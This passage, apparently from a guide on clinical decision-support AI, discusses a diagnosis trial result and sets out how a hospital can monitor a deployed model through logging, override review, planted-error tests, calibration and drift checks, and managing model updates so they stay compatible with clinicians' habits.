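| Correct first diagnosis before using the tool | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first diagnosis afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Yesil Science's conclusion that such software only speeds up confident mistakes seems too harsh. Physicians made about as many mistakes per case in half the time, and a doctor with ten such cases a day would save almost 20 minutes. The worry is justified if a hospital bought the system to prevent errors, or if doctors trust it too much. If the trial had compared the AI only with no help, it would have shown an 11-point gain in accuracy but not that a search engine does as well.

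### Monitoring a system in use

A trial tests one version of a model, with one group of users, over one period. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which a risk score's influence on judges faded over time. A hospital therefore needs to keep measuring the model's effects after a successful trial.

The hospital should start by recording, for every case, the model's version and inputs, exactly what appeared on the screen, the final decision and, later, the outcome. Where possible, it should also record the person's answer before they see the advice. If asking for this every time would take too long or change how people use the advice, the hospital can ask in a random tenth of cases.

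Saving the inputs lets a team catch faults like the one in Allegheny County. A program can recalculate each score from the full records a day later and compare it with the score staff saw. Staff correct and add to records, so some differences are normal, but a sudden rise in the share of inputs equal to zero is not.

The next step is to review overrides and find out who was right, though small numbers can mislead. If a doctor has overruled the model 50 times and was right in 30, the true rate could easily be between 46% and 74%, so the record doesn't yet show that the overrides help. Pooling doctors' overrides by kind of case first works better. If doctors are usually right to overrule the model on blurred scans and usually wrong on clear ones, the hospital has learned which cases to leave to doctors and which to the model.

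Selective labels make some overrides impossible to score. If a doctor sends home a patient whom the model recommended admitting, the hospital may see the result, but if the doctor admits a patient whom the model recommended sending home, nobody learns what would have happened at home. The hospital can ask a second doctor, who hasn't seen the model's recommendation or the first doctor's decision, to review a sample of cases. Where it is safe, the hospital can also withhold the model's advice in a small random share of cases and use the Wisconsin method to estimate how the advice changes errors.

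A good model rarely makes mistakes, so staff can stop checking its advice long before anyone notices. A hospital can test for this with archived cases that have known answers, including some where the model is wrong. Staff should know that such tests happen, and the results must never reach a patient's file. The tests have to be fairly large, because a radiologist who catches all of 30 planted errors could still be missing up to about 10% of the model's errors. Repeating some cases without the model's advice would also show whether staff have lost skill.

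Drift is a gradual decline in the reliability of a model or its users. It can happen because the hospital has a new scanner, the mix of patients has changed or staff have begun to approve everything. A simple way to check the model is to test its calibration. If it gives 500 patients a 20% probability of disease, about 100 should have it, and the number will usually be between 82 and 118. If 130 have it, something has probably changed. To check the users, the hospital can track how often they override the model and how long they take.

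The calibration check can fail when people act on the prediction. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients each have a 40% chance of deteriorating, and early treatment prevents half of the expected cases. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so the model appears to exaggerate the risk, although its warnings were accurate and useful. If the hospital retrained the model on these outcomes, it would predict a lower risk for such patients, and doctors might stop treating them. The records therefore have to include what staff did after each warning.

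### When a better model makes the team worse

An update can lower the team's performance even if it makes the model more accurate. Users learn from experience where a model tends to fail, and an update can move its errors to cases where they have learned to trust it. Bansal and co-authors described this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019).

Suppose a hospital's radiologists read 80 clear scans and 20 blurred ones a week, and are right on 80% of each kind. They have learned to follow the old model on clear scans and ignore it on blurred ones.

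| | Old model | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 clear scans | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Right on the 20 blurred scans | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Model alone | 84 | 88 | 86 |
| Team, if radiologists keep their habits | 92 | 86 | 92 |

Update A is the most accurate model, but the team reads six fewer scans correctly with it, and training can recover only part of that loss. The old model and the radiologists were each more accurate on a different kind of scan, so the team could gain by relying on each where it was better. Update A is more accurate than the radiologists on both kinds, so the best rule based on the kind of scan is now to follow it everywhere, which gives 88 correct readings.

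Bansal and co-authors measure the compatibility of an update as the share of the old model's right answers that the new one also gets right. If update A makes no new mistakes on blurred scans and gets no additional clear scans right, its compatibility is 78/84, or 93%. They found that ordinary retraining can produce updates with low compatibility, and proposed an extra penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

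A larger λ (lambda) makes new mistakes less likely but may reduce accuracy. The penalty is worthwhile only if users know where the old model fails. If they have been following it blindly, update A is better.

Before a hospital installs an update, it can run the new version on recent cases without showing users the results, then list the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If these mistakes cluster in one kind of case, users need to know before the switch. The hospital can then give the update to a few randomly chosen departments first and compare their decisions with those of departments still using the old version. This requires control over when updates happen, so a contract with an outside supplier should let the hospital keep the old version until the comparison is finished.
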